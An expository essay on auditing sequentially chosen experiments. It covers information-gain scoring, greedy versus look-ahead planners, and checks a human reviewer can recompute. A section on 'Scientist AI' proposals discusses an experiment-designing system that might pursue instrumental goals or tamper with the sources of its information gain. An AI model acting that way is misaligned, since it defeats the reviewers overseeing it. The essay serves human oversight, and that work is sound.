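# Auditing experiments chosen for their value to later experiments

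## What a reviewer is asked to approve

Sequential experimental design means choosing experiments one after another, using each result to help decide what to do next. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the use of software to make these choices to Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam started from competing hypotheses, picked experiments that would tell them apart, ran them with laboratory robotics and revised the probability of each hypothesis. In some settings, a person has to approve the machine's choice before anything runs. This is fairly easy when the experiment addresses the question under study. It is harder when the experiment's only purpose is to improve later ones, because its benefit depends on results nobody has yet and choices nobody has made.

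Suppose a laboratory is testing whether a new alloy turns magnetic when cooled. Its spectrometer covers one of four frequency windows per run, and the detector has drifted, so nobody knows which window now contains the alloy's signal. A run in the right window will show two lines if the alloy turns magnetic and one if it doesn't. A run in any other window will be blank. The laboratory has two runs left, and its planning software proposes using the first on a reference sample. The sample has a different known line in every window, so one run will show how far the detector has drifted, but it will reveal nothing about the alloy.

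### How a planner puts a number on an experiment

The planner works from a statistical model of the laboratory. Its probabilities before an experiment are called the *prior*, and those after it the *posterior*. Suppose the prior gives the alloy a 50% chance of being magnetic and each window a 25% chance of being the right one. The team measures the alloy in window one and sees nothing. The posterior now gives window one no chance of being the right one and each of the others a one-third chance, while the alloy still has a 50% chance of being magnetic.

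*Entropy* measures how much uncertainty such a set of probabilities contains. For probabilities *p* it is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p*, in bits. A yes-or-no question at 50–50 has an entropy of 1 bit, at 90–10 it has 0.47 bits, and a settled question has none. The expected information gain (EIG) of an experiment is the average drop in entropy that the model predicts from it. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, credit the statistician Lindley with pioneering this approach in 1956. In their notation θ is the quantity of interest, ξ the design and *y* the result:

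EIG(ξ) = H[p(θ)] − average over *y* of H[p(θ | ξ, *y*)]

The average covers results that the model simulates, so a wrong model gives a wrong EIG even when the arithmetic is correct. For the alloy, a run in window one has a 3/4 chance of a blank, which leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty, and a 1/4 chance of an answer, which leaves none, so its EIG is 0.25 bits. The reference run has an EIG of zero.

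Which run ranks higher depends on what the planner counts as the quantity of interest. If θ includes the detector's position as well as the alloy, the reference run gains 2 bits and the alloy run only 1.06, so calibration ranks higher even without counting its value to later experiments. It would rank higher by the same margin if no alloy run were ever to follow. A reviewer who sees "2 bits" on a form therefore needs to know which quantities θ includes.

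### From the greedy rule to the learned policy

A greedy (one-step) rule picks the design with the highest score for the next experiment alone. After each result, it updates the posterior and repeats. With θ restricted to the alloy, the greedy rule picks window one and, if the result is blank, window two. Two attempts have a one-half chance of including the right window, so the two runs yield an expected 0.5 bits.

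Look-ahead planning also computes what later experiments could gain after each possible result. With a horizon of two, the reference run gains 0 bits now and 1 bit afterwards, because the second run is then certain to use the right window. The total is 1 bit, compared with 0.5 bits without it. The reference run's immediate shortfall is 0.25 bits, the amount the best single run would have gained. The follow-up plan has four branches, one for each position of the detector. In each branch, the laboratory measures the alloy where the reference line has shown the signal to be.

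Foster and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which the task is to place two breakpoints on a line from 0 to 1 so that the segments are as equal as possible. The greedy rule puts the first point at 1/2 and then has to put the second at 1/4 or 3/4. The best pair is 1/3 and 2/3, but anyone judging the first point alone would call 1/3 a mistake.

A design policy is a function from all past designs and results to the next design. The look-ahead policy for the alloy is to run the reference sample, then measure in the window it indicates. A fixed list of experiments is also a policy, one that ignores results. The greedy rule is a policy too, although people calculate its next choice when they need it instead of writing out a full table.

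A learned design policy stores the function in a neural network. To train theirs, Foster and colleagues draw a value of θ from the prior, let the network choose a whole campaign of experiments while the model simulates the results, and score the complete history. The score compares how probable that history is under the true θ with its average probability under a set of values that includes others drawn from the prior. Training adjusts the network to raise this score over many simulated campaigns. The method is practical because it needs no posterior or EIG for the individual steps. During the real campaign, the network produces each design in milliseconds. This speed matters in their motivating example, an adaptive opinion survey, because the participant will not wait while a computer works out the next question.

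The same efficiency leaves a reviewer with less information. A network trained in this way could well propose the reference run, and in the alloy problem that would be the right choice. But it would output only a setting for the spectrometer, without a score or a statement of what comes next.

### What there is to ask

"Should this run go ahead?" bundles together at least five questions, which call for different evidence:

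- Is the experiment safe and affordable in itself?
- Has the planner computed its stated value correctly?
- Is the model behind that value sound?
- Will the follow-up experiments happen?
- Does the system pursue the stated aim?

The safety assessment changes least when an experiment's value lies in later experiments, because a reference sample is just as toxic or harmless whatever the plan for it. The assessment of affordability changes more, because the price of the calibration now includes the alloy run that makes it worthwhile. Approving a harmless first step is also risky when its value depends on a hazardous later one. Approval of the first step does not extend to the second, but the laboratory will have spent money that only the second can recover, and the reviewer will face real pressure to approve it.

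A reviewer can check the arithmetic of a greedy proposal by recomputing one score per candidate from the current posterior. Checking a look-ahead value also requires a calculation for each possible result, including the choice of the next design. This is easy with four branches, but a long campaign with continuous measurements has far too many to check by hand, so the reviewer must either check a sample or trust the planner's approximation.

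Any selection rule depends on the model, but look-ahead depends on it over more runs. Suppose the planner assumes that the detector stays put after drifting, but it actually jumps to a random window before every run. The reference reading is then useless by the time the alloy is measured. Calibrating first yields 0.25 bits over the two runs and measuring the alloy twice yields 0.44, which reverses the planner's ranking. The reviewer could not have seen this from the original calculation, and the reference run would have looked normal.

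The value of the reference run depends on whether the follow-ups happen, which a greedy score ignores because it counts only the experiment being proposed. The second run might not take place, because the instrument may break or another group may take the slot. If it takes place with probability *q*, calibrating first is worth *q* bits and measuring first is worth 0.25 + 0.25*q* bits, so calibrating first is better only if *q* exceeds one third. The person who controls the budget and the booking calendar can probably estimate *q* better than the planner can.

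The system's aim also becomes harder to check. Under a greedy rule with a published score, a proposal that scores badly stands out, and the reviewer can ask why the system made it. Once the laboratory accepts investments in later experiments, a bad immediate score is no longer suspicious. A software fault, or an objective that rewards something other than knowledge of the alloy, could produce the same request for a reference run. King points out that the physical world may be noisy and hard to understand, but it does not set out to mislead the scientist. This gives the reviewer some reason to trust an experiment's results, but no reason to trust the system's motives for choosing it.

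### Before, during and after

Before an experiment, a reviewer can check its hazards, cost and arithmetic, and whether the model is plausible. The reviewer should also require a written follow-up plan at this stage, because a plan written after the result can be made to fit any result.

Monitoring during the campaign means comparing what happens with that plan. If the reference line puts the signal in window three, the next run should measure the alloy there. If the planner proposes another reference run instead, there may be a good reason, such as a faint line. But a campaign can also drift into endless preparation this way, because each run is justified by the value of later ones. Without a written plan, the reviewer can't tell that the promised value has been postponed. When a learned policy issues designs in milliseconds, nobody can approve each one, so reviewers have to examine the network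 before the campaign starts or the records after it ends.

An audit after the campaign checks whether the predicted gain was realised, and hindsight makes this harder to judge. If the reference run shows that the signal was in window one, the calibration would look like a waste, because measuring the alloy straight away would have answered the question in a single run. Calibrating was still the right choice given what the laboratory knew. In half of all cases, those where the signal lies in window one or two, the greedy plan would also have found the answer within its two runs. One campaign is therefore weak evidence about the planner. A fair audit compares predicted with realised gains over many campaigns, which requires a record of the prior, the model, the rejected candidates and the predicted value, stored at the time of each decision. King lists complete provenance and accountability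 among the requirements for developing automated science, and an audit of experiments chosen for their value to later ones can hardly start without them.

### Scientific AI without goals of its own

The question of aim is sharpest in proposals for machines that help with science but have no aims. King's "AI Scientist" is by definition an agent, a system that plans and acts. The similarly named "Scientist AI" of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, generates theories to explain data and estimates probabilities, but does not act to bring about a preferred state of the world. The paper bases agency on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Its design keeps the intelligence, cuts back the affordances and tries to remove the goals.

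Such a system can still help choose experiments. In their scheme, it maintains a distribution over theories and samples informative experiments, meaning those whose outcomes are likely to reduce uncertainty over the theories. Humans run or simulate these experiments, and the results become part of the data for the next cycle. Since nobody can list all possible experiments, they propose training a generator to sample experiments with greater information gain more often, and using the Scientist AI as a guardrail to screen out dangerous or unethical candidates.

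This is a one-step score, which doesn't count what an experiment contributes to later ones. A reference run would get credit only if the theories under comparison include theories about the instrument. Because the generator samples at random, it will sometimes propose an experiment with a mediocre score by chance, so reviewers can't treat a low immediate score as a sign that it is planning for later experiments.

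Extending the scheme to whole campaigns would work against its purpose. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed when it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A look-ahead planner comes close to meeting this definition, even if it ranks courses of action only by the state of knowledge they lead to. Bengio and colleagues warn that asking the system for action plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals (subgoals adopted because they help with some other goal), even without a formal reward. They also warn that a system designing experiments might tamper with the sources of its information gain, and they would exclude such tampering from the experiment's scope. They list a short planning horizon among the ways to make agents less dangerous. A horizon of one experiment is the shortest possible, and in the alloy laboratory using it means losing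 half a bit of information.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects to the screening step, in which one Scientist AI proposes experiments and a more powerful one judges their safety. It argues that if the design makes such systems trustworthy, it is unclear why a second one is needed as a filter. Bengio and colleagues answer that the second system provides redundancy, since someone could misuse the first or accidentally turn it into an agent. This dispute is only about safety screening, and a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm does not assess whether an experiment's value to later experiments justifies running it.

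Later papers from LawZero, the organisation building the system, move the choice of experiments further away from the model. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) states that the system performs no experiments and has no drive to resolve uncertainty by intervening in the world. When two theories fit the data equally well, it averages over both and does not look for an experiment to separate them. The training method also rules out objectives that optimise anticipated future performance, which is what a look-ahead planner optimises.

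Somebody still has to choose the experiments. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address the objection that a competitive system would have to run experiments and gather information. They answer that human processes or a scaffold (ordinary program code around the model) can supply the agency, while the model only predicts. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes to deploy a software patch while the predictor forecasts the likely consequences. Bengio and colleagues require that explicit, audited criteria govern every selection the scaffold makes. Such a criterion is easy to picture for a greedy score, but for a look-ahead value it would have to include the model of the later experiments and the plan for them.

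The 2026 paper allows a call to a tool, such as a database query or simulation, only when it reduces the error on the current query. Read literally, this rule excludes a call that benefits only a later query, and the reference run is the laboratory version of such a call. The paper also warns that many individually acceptable outputs could add up to a larger effect. It therefore sets one risk threshold for each release and another for the whole deployment, and treats the second as something to check or assume separately. A reviewer who approves one experiment at a time has much the same problem, since soundly approving each of twenty experiments does not amount to approving the campaign. Bengio and colleagues leave safety cases for agentic scaffolds to future work, and a program that plans a series of experiments would be such a scaffold.

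## What a reviewer can recompute

When value is measured as information gain, an exact relation connects the value of single runs to the value of the whole campaign. This relation leads to a short inequality that a reviewer can apply to any proposal with a poor immediate score.

### How the gains of single steps add up

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, meant his measure for experiments whose purpose is knowledge about the world, as opposed to a decision. The EIG is the average drop in entropy, but a second formula gives the same number and is often easier to check, because it needs no posterior:

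EIG(ξ) = average over θ and *y* of log₂ [ p(*y* | θ, ξ) / p(*y* | ξ) ]

The numerator is the probability of the result if θ is the true value. The denominator is the probability of the same result averaged over the prior on θ. An experiment is informative if knowing θ would make its result much easier to predict.

For example, a yes-or-no hypothesis starts at 50–50, and a crude reading is right 80% of the time. Averaged over the prior, each result has a probability of 0.5. A right result gives log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.678 bits, and a wrong one gives log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.322 bits. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these average 0.278 bits.

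Later in a campaign, the posterior from the results so far takes the place of the prior, and the score becomes a conditional EIG. Theorem 1 of Foster and colleagues states that a policy's total EIG is the sum of the conditional EIGs of its steps, averaged over the histories that the policy could produce. The proof is short. Write H₀ for the entropy at the start, H₁ for the entropy after the first result, and so on. Each step's EIG is the expected difference between two neighbours, so for three steps the sum is the average of

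(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + (H₂ − H₃) = H₀ − H₃

Every intermediate entropy is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel and the sum equals the entropy at the start minus the expected entropy at the end.

One consequence is that "value to later experiments" is not a bonus on top of the scores. If a calibration helps a later measurement, the help already appears in the later measurement's score, and a form that adds it again counts it twice. The theorem also gives a ceiling. If θ has a finite number of possible values, entropy cannot fall below zero, so no campaign on a 50–50 question can have an EIG above 1 bit. (A continuous quantity has no such ceiling, because its entropy can keep falling.)

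The equality holds only on average. Suppose a first crude reading moves the probabilities for and against the hypothesis from 50–50 to 80–20, and a second one contradicts it and returns them to 50–50. The second run then has a realised gain of −0.278 bits, even though the planner and the instrument worked correctly.

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that after each result the software has to update its probabilities for every unknown in the model. These include the *nuisance parameters*, which the model needs but nobody wants to learn about for their own sake. Updating all of the unknowns guarantees that the step scores add up to the total.

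### The test for a low-scoring proposal

Call the proposed design *a* and the greedy choice *g*, and write *L* for the later payoff that follows each of them. By the theorem, *a* is the better start if EIG(*a*) + *L*(*a*) is greater than EIG(*g*) + *L*(*g*). Rearranged, the condition is

*L*(*a*) − *L*(*g*) > EIG(*g*) − EIG(*a*)

The right-hand side is the immediate shortfall, which is never negative because *g* has the highest available score. The proposal has to raise the later payoff by more than this shortfall.

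The left-hand side is a difference, so reporting only *L*(*a*) is not enough to compute it. The planner also has to report the same quantity for the greedy choice, because a fair comparison must include what the remaining runs could teach us after that choice.

The continuation used in *L*(*g*) also matters. If the greedy rule makes the remaining choices, the test shows whether the proposed plan beats the greedy rule. If the best possible plan follows *g*, the test shows whether *a* has to come first. A proposal can pass the first version and fail the second, so a planner or designer choosing the version that makes the planner look better will report the first.

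The inequality also applies when the follow-ups may not happen. If the remaining runs go ahead with probability *q* regardless of which design comes first, both later payoffs are multiplied by *q*. The proposal is then better only if *q* exceeds the immediate shortfall divided by the gain in later payoff. In the alloy laboratory, this threshold was 0.25 divided by 0.75, or one third.

An experiment can help later ones without improving calibration. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a survey in which a participant compares two baskets of goods. Because abrupt changes can confuse people, a budget limits how much the baskets may change from question to question over the whole campaign. A question close to the previous one may have a lower EIG and still be the better choice, because it leaves more of the budget for later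 questions. In such cases *L*(*a*) and *L*(*g*) must both come from plans that stay within the budget.

### A calibration that scores zero

The following example is an invention for illustration, small enough to check with a pocket calculator. A laboratory gives a hypothesis a 50% chance of being true. Its instrument has either normal or reversed polarity, also at 50–50 and independent of the hypothesis. The laboratory can choose among three kinds of run:

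- A precise reading gives the right answer if the polarity is normal and the opposite answer if it is reversed.
- A calibration reveals the polarity and nothing else.
- A crude reading bypasses the polarity and is right 80% of the time.

Two runs are available, and the polarity stays the same between them. The only quantity of interest is the hypothesis.

The calibration scores 0 bits because its result is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false. The precise reading also scores 0 bits while the polarity is unknown. The crude reading scores 0.278 bits, so the greedy rule picks it. The hypothesis then has a probability of 0.8 or 0.2, the other two runs still score 0 bits, and the greedy rule picks the crude reading again. The two crude readings agree with probability 0.68, leaving 0.323 bits of entropy, and disagree with probability 0.32, leaving 1 bit. The expected final entropy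 is 0.539 bits, so the greedy rule gains 0.461 bits of information.

| Plan | EIG of first run | Later payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude, then crude | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.461 |
| Calibrate, then precise | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Precise, then calibrate | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(The first row is off by 0.001 because of rounding.) Calibrating first yields 0.278 bits less immediately but 0.818 bits more later, so it passes the test by 0.539 bits. It remains the better start as long as the second run has at least a 34% chance of happening. No plan can do better, because 1 bit is the maximum. *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (2011) makes the general point that repeating the best single experiment does not always give the best series, and the greedy rule's failure here is an example.

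The last two rows of the table contain the same two runs in a different order. Foster and colleagues prove that the order of past experiments affects neither the total nor the best continuation, provided the results are independent given θ, which here must include the polarity. Yet whichever run comes second gets the whole bit. A step's score therefore shows when the uncertainty fell, and is a poor guide to which experiment deserves the credit. A reviewer who judged runs by their own scores would reject the calibration if it came first but accept it if it came second.

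The example also shows why the condition about nuisance parameters matters. Software that stores only the probability of the hypothesis cannot record the result of the calibration, so it would give a score of zero to the precise reading that follows and to the whole plan. If a planner never proposes calibrations, it is worth checking whether it stores the nuisance parameters before concluding that calibration is useless.

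With three runs available, the two versions of the test give different results. Three crude readings yield 0.594 bits. Calibrating first and then taking a precise reading yields 1 bit with a run to spare, so the proposal beats the greedy rule by 0.406 bits. A crude reading followed by a calibration and a precise reading also yields 1 bit. Compared with that plan, calibrating first raises the information gained from later runs by 0.278 bits, which exactly offsets the immediate shortfall, so the two plans tie. The laboratory still needs the calibration but can take a crude reading first, which is useful to know if the reference material is expensive or the person who prepares it is away.

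### Bits about what?

As in the alloy laboratory, the score depends on the target. If the polarity is also part of the target, the laboratory starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and the calibration scores 1 bit immediately. The precise reading also scores 1 bit, because it reveals whether the hypothesis and the polarity match, while the crude reading still scores 0.278. The greedy rule now selects the precise reading and the calibration, in either order, which together determine both the hypothesis and the polarity without any need to plan ahead.

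Widening the target to include every switch can reward irrelevant calibrations. Suppose the instrument has ten more switches, each at 50–50, that don't affect any reading of the hypothesis. If all of them count as targets, calibrating any one scores 1 bit, the same as calibrating the polarity. The greedy rule could then use both runs on irrelevant switches and still get an excellent score. With the narrow target, those calibrations score zero now and add nothing to later scores, so look-ahead planning never prefers them to calibrating the polarity.

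Rainforth and colleagues note that one can define an EIG for almost any quantity, including future predictions. *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (2019) uses the word "focused" for designs that maximise information about parameters the user has selected. That selection is a decision about the purpose of the work and cannot be calculated. If the information listed for a calibration is about the instrument, the proposal has not yet shown that the calibration has any value for the hypothesis. If it is about the hypothesis, it must come from a later run, and the reviewer should ask which one.

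### Why the greedy rule often does well anyway

The calibration example is constructed to disfavour the greedy rule. In many problems, measurements partly duplicate one another, so each one adds less the more the laboratory already has, a property called *submodularity*. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) explains that when information gain is submodular, greedy selection achieves at least a constant fraction of the best possible gain. Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Myopic Bayesian Design of Experiments via Posterior Sampling and Probabilistic Programming*, cite a similar guarantee for campaigns that adapt to their results.

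Calibration breaks the property because the precise reading is worth nothing alone and 1 bit after the calibration, so its value rises with what the laboratory already has. The greedy rule is then not guaranteed any constant fraction of the best plan's value. If the crude reading were right only 55% of the time, the greedy rule would finish with 0.014 bits, while the calibration plan would still yield 1 bit.

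*A brief note on submodular optimization* (2025) gives a milder example, about where to place sensors whose errors are correlated. Switching on a third sensor increases the gain from the second, because one reading helps to correct the other. This happens only when the correlation is strong enough, and returns still diminish when it is weak.

A reviewer can quickly check whether a plan's claimed value is plausible. If the claimed value is many times the greedy total, the plan must include experiments that make one another more valuable, and someone should be able to name them. For example, one reading might determine the sign of another, or one sensor might measure another's error. If nobody can name such a pair, the high figure more likely comes from a calculation error.

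### Checking a plan without solving the planning problem

Consider a campaign of five experiments, with ten designs to choose from each time and three possible results per experiment. The work of checking depends heavily on the claim:

| What the reviewer checks | Calculation | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The one-step scores of all designs for the next run | 10 × 3 | 30 design–result pairs |
| The value of one fixed follow-up plan | 3⁵ | 243 result sequences |
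| The full planning tree | (10 × 3)⁵ | 24.3 million paths |

A fixed plan is much smaller because its designs are already chosen. It has one design for the start, one for each of the three possible first results, and so on, for a total of 121 entries. For each of the 243 result sequences, the reviewer calculates its probability and the entropy left at the end. By the theorem, the plan's total EIG is the initial entropy minus the probability-weighted average of these final entropies, so the reviewer doesn't need to score the intermediate steps.

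To compare the plan with the greedy rule, the reviewer also has to work out what the greedy rule would do. This means checking 30 design–result pairs at each of 121 positions, or 3,630 in total, and then another 243 sequences to value the outcome. The whole comparison involves about 4,100 cases, while the tree has about 6,000 times as many paths. It establishes that the stated plan beats the greedy one under the model. It doesn't establish whether a third plan would do better, but a reviewer usually doesn't need to settle that to decide on approval.

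It would often be unreasonable to ask for proof that a plan is optimal. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* points out that finding the most informative set of measurements is NP-hard, which means that the running time of every known method grows extremely fast with the size of the problem in the worst case. Occasionally a plan reaches the ceiling, as in the calibration example, and this proves it optimal. The ceiling also limits how much better another plan could be. If the greedy total is within 0.05 bits of the ceiling, no plan can improve on it by more than 0.05 bits.

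These counts slightly overstate the fixed plan's advantage. A computer can easily work through 24.3 million paths of a simple model. Because the order of past experiments does not matter, many paths also lead to the same data, leaving only about 278,000 distinct sets of five design–result pairs. But the tree soon becomes too large to work through. With ten experiments it has 590 trillion paths, while a fixed plan has 59,049 result sequences.

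When results are continuous, a reviewer can't list every possible sequence but can sample them. The software draws a true θ from the prior, follows the plan with simulated results and records the entropy at the end. A few thousand repetitions give an average with a known margin of error. Computing time is rarely a good reason to skip this. An overnight simulation is quick and cheap compared with a single round of a typical materials study, which Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, put at days to weeks and hundreds to thousands of dollars.

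### How much a greedy score reveals

The argument that greedy rules are easier to follow rests on the thirty pairs and on there being no plan to interpret. *PASOA* (2024) describes the greedy choice as one made as if the experiment were the last, so checking that choice doesn't show whether the campaign is making progress.

Even the short check can take a lot of computation, because the denominator of the EIG formula is the probability of a result averaged over the prior. When there are only a few possible results, the software can calculate this probability for each one. When results are continuous, it usually has to simulate *N* results and average over *M* further values of θ for each, a method called nested Monte Carlo. Rainforth and colleagues give its mean squared error as roughly *a*/*N* + *b*/*M*² for some constants *a* and *b*, with computation proportional to *N* × *M*. Even with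 the best balance of *N* and *M*, cutting the typical error by a factor of ten takes about a thousand times the computation.

The estimate is also biased for any finite *M*. The basic version is too high on average. If the inner average also includes the θ that produced the result, the estimate is too low on average. Rainforth and colleagues suggest using both kinds of estimate to bracket the true value. Newer methods remove the bias but can still require a lot of computation.

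Because the scores are estimated from noisy simulations, two correct calculations of the same score can differ. If the leading designs have similar scores, the two calculations can put different designs first, so a reviewer who finds a different top design has not necessarily shown that the system broke its rule. The noise also tends to exaggerate the immediate shortfall of a lower-scoring proposal, because the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high by chance. Re-estimating the top few designs with fresh simulations largely removes this bias.

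Even a score that a reviewer can reproduce exactly can change a lot when its assumptions change. The score of 0.278 bits for the crude reading is based on an accuracy of 80% and a prior of 50–50. It would rise to 0.531 with an accuracy of 90%, or fall to 0.056 with the original accuracy and a prior of 95–5. A reviewer who sees only the score on a form can't tell how much it depends on these assumptions. It is useful to vary the inputs within the range that experts consider plausible and check whether the ranking changes.

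Some one-step rules are harder to reproduce than the EIG. Kandasamy and colleagues propose a method that draws one value of θ at random from the posterior, treats it as true and picks the experiment that looks best under it. This rule is greedy, but a reviewer cannot reproduce the choice without that draw, and another draw could lead to a different experiment. In their three-dimensional problem, the method evaluated a grid of 27,000 candidate designs. They used 50 simulated results per candidate, so one choice involves 1.35 million simulated results.

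Bayesian optimisation has the same structure, although it searches for the best settings rather than for knowledge as such. Yu and colleagues explain that its acquisition function balances *exploitation*, trying settings that the model predicts will do well, against *exploration*, trying settings for which its predictions are uncertain. This adds an ambiguity, because a reviewer cannot always tell from a single score which of the two led to a choice. For simplicity, Yu and colleagues also recommend software with these strategies preconfigured. This suits a busy laboratory, but its staff may not know which score they are approving.

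The greedy rule is therefore easier to review, but only because the reviewer doesn't have to check a follow-up plan. They still have to check the model, the prior and the estimation error.

### What a look-ahead planner can hand over

A look-ahead planner has to estimate the later payoff, and the method it uses determines what a reviewer can inspect. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (Huan and Marzouk, 2016) states the full problem as a dynamic program, in which the value of a design is its own EIG plus the expected value of acting optimally afterwards. The paper shows that the greedy rule and the fixed batch of experiments are special cases. The program can rarely be solved exactly, so every practical planner approximates it.

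*Rollouts* are the simplest approximation. For each candidate, the planner simulates a result, uses a default rule to choose the remaining experiments, and averages the gain over many repetitions. The planner can give the simulated campaigns to a reviewer, who can read some of them to see which experiments produced the gain. The estimated value depends on the default rule. The greedy rule is good enough in the calibration example because it picks the precise reading once the polarity is known, so the rollouts correctly value calibrating first at 1 bit.

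Now suppose that two independent switches can each reverse the precise reading, each needs its own calibration, and three runs are available. The best plan is to calibrate both switches and then take the precise reading, which gains 1 bit. But after one calibration, the second calibration still scores zero, so the greedy default takes two crude readings instead and gains 0.461 bits. Starting with a crude reading and continuing greedily gains 0.594 bits. The rollouts therefore rank the crude reading first and miss the best plan.

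Apart from sampling error, the mistake can only make a proposal's estimated value too low under the model, because the default rule is one the laboratory could actually follow. If an unusual proposal scores higher than the greedy rule in the rollouts, the reviewer can therefore trust that result as much as they trust the model. If it scores lower, a better continuation may still exist.

A *scenario tree* makes the continuation explicit. Guo and colleagues' planner chooses a design, simulates one or more possible results, chooses a design for each result, and repeats this to a limited depth. Each design has an estimated EIG, and the planner adjusts all the designs together to maximise the total. With two simulated results per step and three steps beyond the next, the tree contains 15 designs. The tree is close to a follow-up plan, and a reviewer can trace its branches.

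Guo and colleagues recommend simulating only one or two results per step, because in their tests more results took longer and made little difference to performance. With a single simulated result per step, the tree contains only one simulated sequence of experiments and results. In the calibration example, it might show a precise reading after "normal polarity" but nothing after "reversed". The planner may still choose well, but a reviewer cannot check the missing branch. The laboratory also carries out only the first design. After the real result, the planner builds a new tree, which may look quite different, so the follow-up in the original tree is not binding unless someone makes it so.

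The tree's own estimate of its value may also be unreliable. The planner draws the random numbers behind its simulated results once and keeps them fixed while it adjusts the designs, so the designs can fit those particular results. A simple remedy is to value the finished plan on fresh simulated results, the same calculation a reviewer would use for any fixed plan.

For speed, Guo and colleagues also make an approximation that the tree does not show. They replace exact updating with a neural network that estimates the posterior after each imagined result. In the survey problem with the smaller budget, the greedy version of their planner gained 5.26 on average before the budget ran out. The average was 7.03 when the planner looked one step beyond the next question and 6.36 when it looked three steps beyond. The uncertainty ranges of the last two figures overlap, although the same order appeared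 with the larger budget. Guo and colleagues suggest that the network's errors may accumulate along the deeper branches. The longer horizon may therefore have made the choices worse, even though it looks more thorough on a form. *PASOA* also reports that look-ahead methods are more complex and do not always perform better.

The horizon can also hide part of an experiment's value, because the planner counts no gains beyond it. If a calibration's only benefit comes in the sixth experiment and the horizon extends only four ahead, its computed value is zero. The reviewer should therefore ask for the horizon along with the value. Some planners also discount later gains, so the sum is no longer the campaign's total EIG and the reviewer cannot compare it with the ceiling.

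*Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) explains when planners use something other than a scenario tree. Trees become impractical as the number of experiments grows. Dynamic programming can handle many experiments, but only if about ten numbers or fewer can describe the state of the system. When there are many experiments and the state takes more numbers to describe, the paper suggests either an approximate dynamic program or a return to the greedy rule. Huan and Marzouk's approximate version fits a regression to simulated campaigns and uses it to predict the later reward from the current state of knowledge. A reviewer checking why such a planner chose a calibration can therefore see a predicted reward, but not the later experiments expected to produce it. To get a plan, the reviewer has to run the planner forward through possible results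 and record its choices.

The same method works on a learned design policy, which supplies neither a score nor a plan. Foster and colleagues' network always gives the same design for the same history. With three possible results and five steps, 121 queries would list every design it could choose, which takes less than a second at milliseconds per query. The reviewer then has a fixed follow-up plan and can value it like any other. The queries don't explain why the network chose its designs, but this check doesn't require an explanation. As long as nobody retrains the network, the plan is also more binding than a scenario tree, because the network will choose the same designs it gave when queried.

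With continuous results, the reviewer has to sample histories and may not be able to compute the total exactly. Foster and colleagues give lower and upper bounds on a policy's total EIG that a computer can estimate by simulation. If the lower bound for the proposed policy is above the upper bound for the greedy one, the proposed policy has the higher total EIG. In their test of locating hidden signal sources, the learned policy's lower bound was 10.9 and the upper bound for an approximate greedy method was 9.1. An exact greedy rule might have done better than the approximate one, so the result shows that one program outperformed another, but not that planning ahead outperforms exact greedy choice.

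The lower bound is the same score used to train the network. With *L* comparison values drawn from the prior, it can never exceed log(*L* + 1), so certifying a gain of 10 nats takes at least 22,000 comparison values. With fewer, an excellent policy and a merely good one can both score near the limit, and the reviewer would wrongly conclude that planning had gained nothing.

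## How a promised later payoff can turn out wrong

The checks so far assume that the planner's model is correct and that the laboratory keeps to its schedule. A plan can pass them all and still deliver nothing if somebody cancels the second run, the instrument changes in the meantime, or the model was wrong from the start. In the calibration example, a calibration followed by a precise reading yields 1 bit about the hypothesis, while two crude readings yield 0.278 bits and then another 0.182. We can calculate from these figures how much disruption the plan can tolerate.

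### When the follow-up changes or never happens

Calibrating first is better only if the probability *q* of the second run exceeds 0.278 / (1 − 0.182), or about 34%. This assumes that *q* is the same whichever run comes first, which may overstate the case for calibrating. A calibration produces no result about the hypothesis, and a manager who needs to save money may find it easier to stop a project that has no results yet. If the second run is certain after a crude reading, its probability after a calibration must exceed 46% for calibrating first to be better. The reviewer should therefore ask for the probability of a second run after each possible first step.

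A plan that needs more preparation can fail more easily. When two switches need calibrating before the precise reading, the plan yields its 1 bit only if both later runs take place. If each run has a probability *r* of following the one before it, the plan is worth *r*² bits and three crude readings are worth 0.278 + 0.182*r* + 0.133*r*² bits. The plan is worth more only if *r* is above 68%, twice the threshold for a single calibration.

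The follow-up can also go ahead with the wrong design. *ACTION-BED* (Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth, 2026) starts from the standard principle that a rational agent plans assuming it will act optimally later. Laboratories don't always act optimally. If a technician takes a crude reading out of habit after the calibration, the campaign gains 0.278 bits, less than the greedy plan would have. The calibration is worth it only if the precise reading follows in at least a quarter of cases.

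The laboratory's own records are the best check on all of these probabilities. If only five of its last twenty calibrations led to the measurement that justified them, the reviewer can estimate *q* at about 25%, which is below 34%. Booking the calibration and the measurement as a single block is an easy way to raise *q*.

### When conditions change between runs

Suppose the polarity flips between the two runs with probability *f*. The calibration is then out of date with probability *f*, and the precise reading gives the right answer with probability 1 − *f*. It leaves an entropy of H(*f*), so the plan yields 1 − H(*f*) bits. The crude readings bypass the polarity and still yield 0.461. The greedy plan wins once H(*f*) exceeds 0.539, which happens at a flip probability of about 12%. (Above 88% the calibration wins again, because a polarity that nearly always flips is predictable.)

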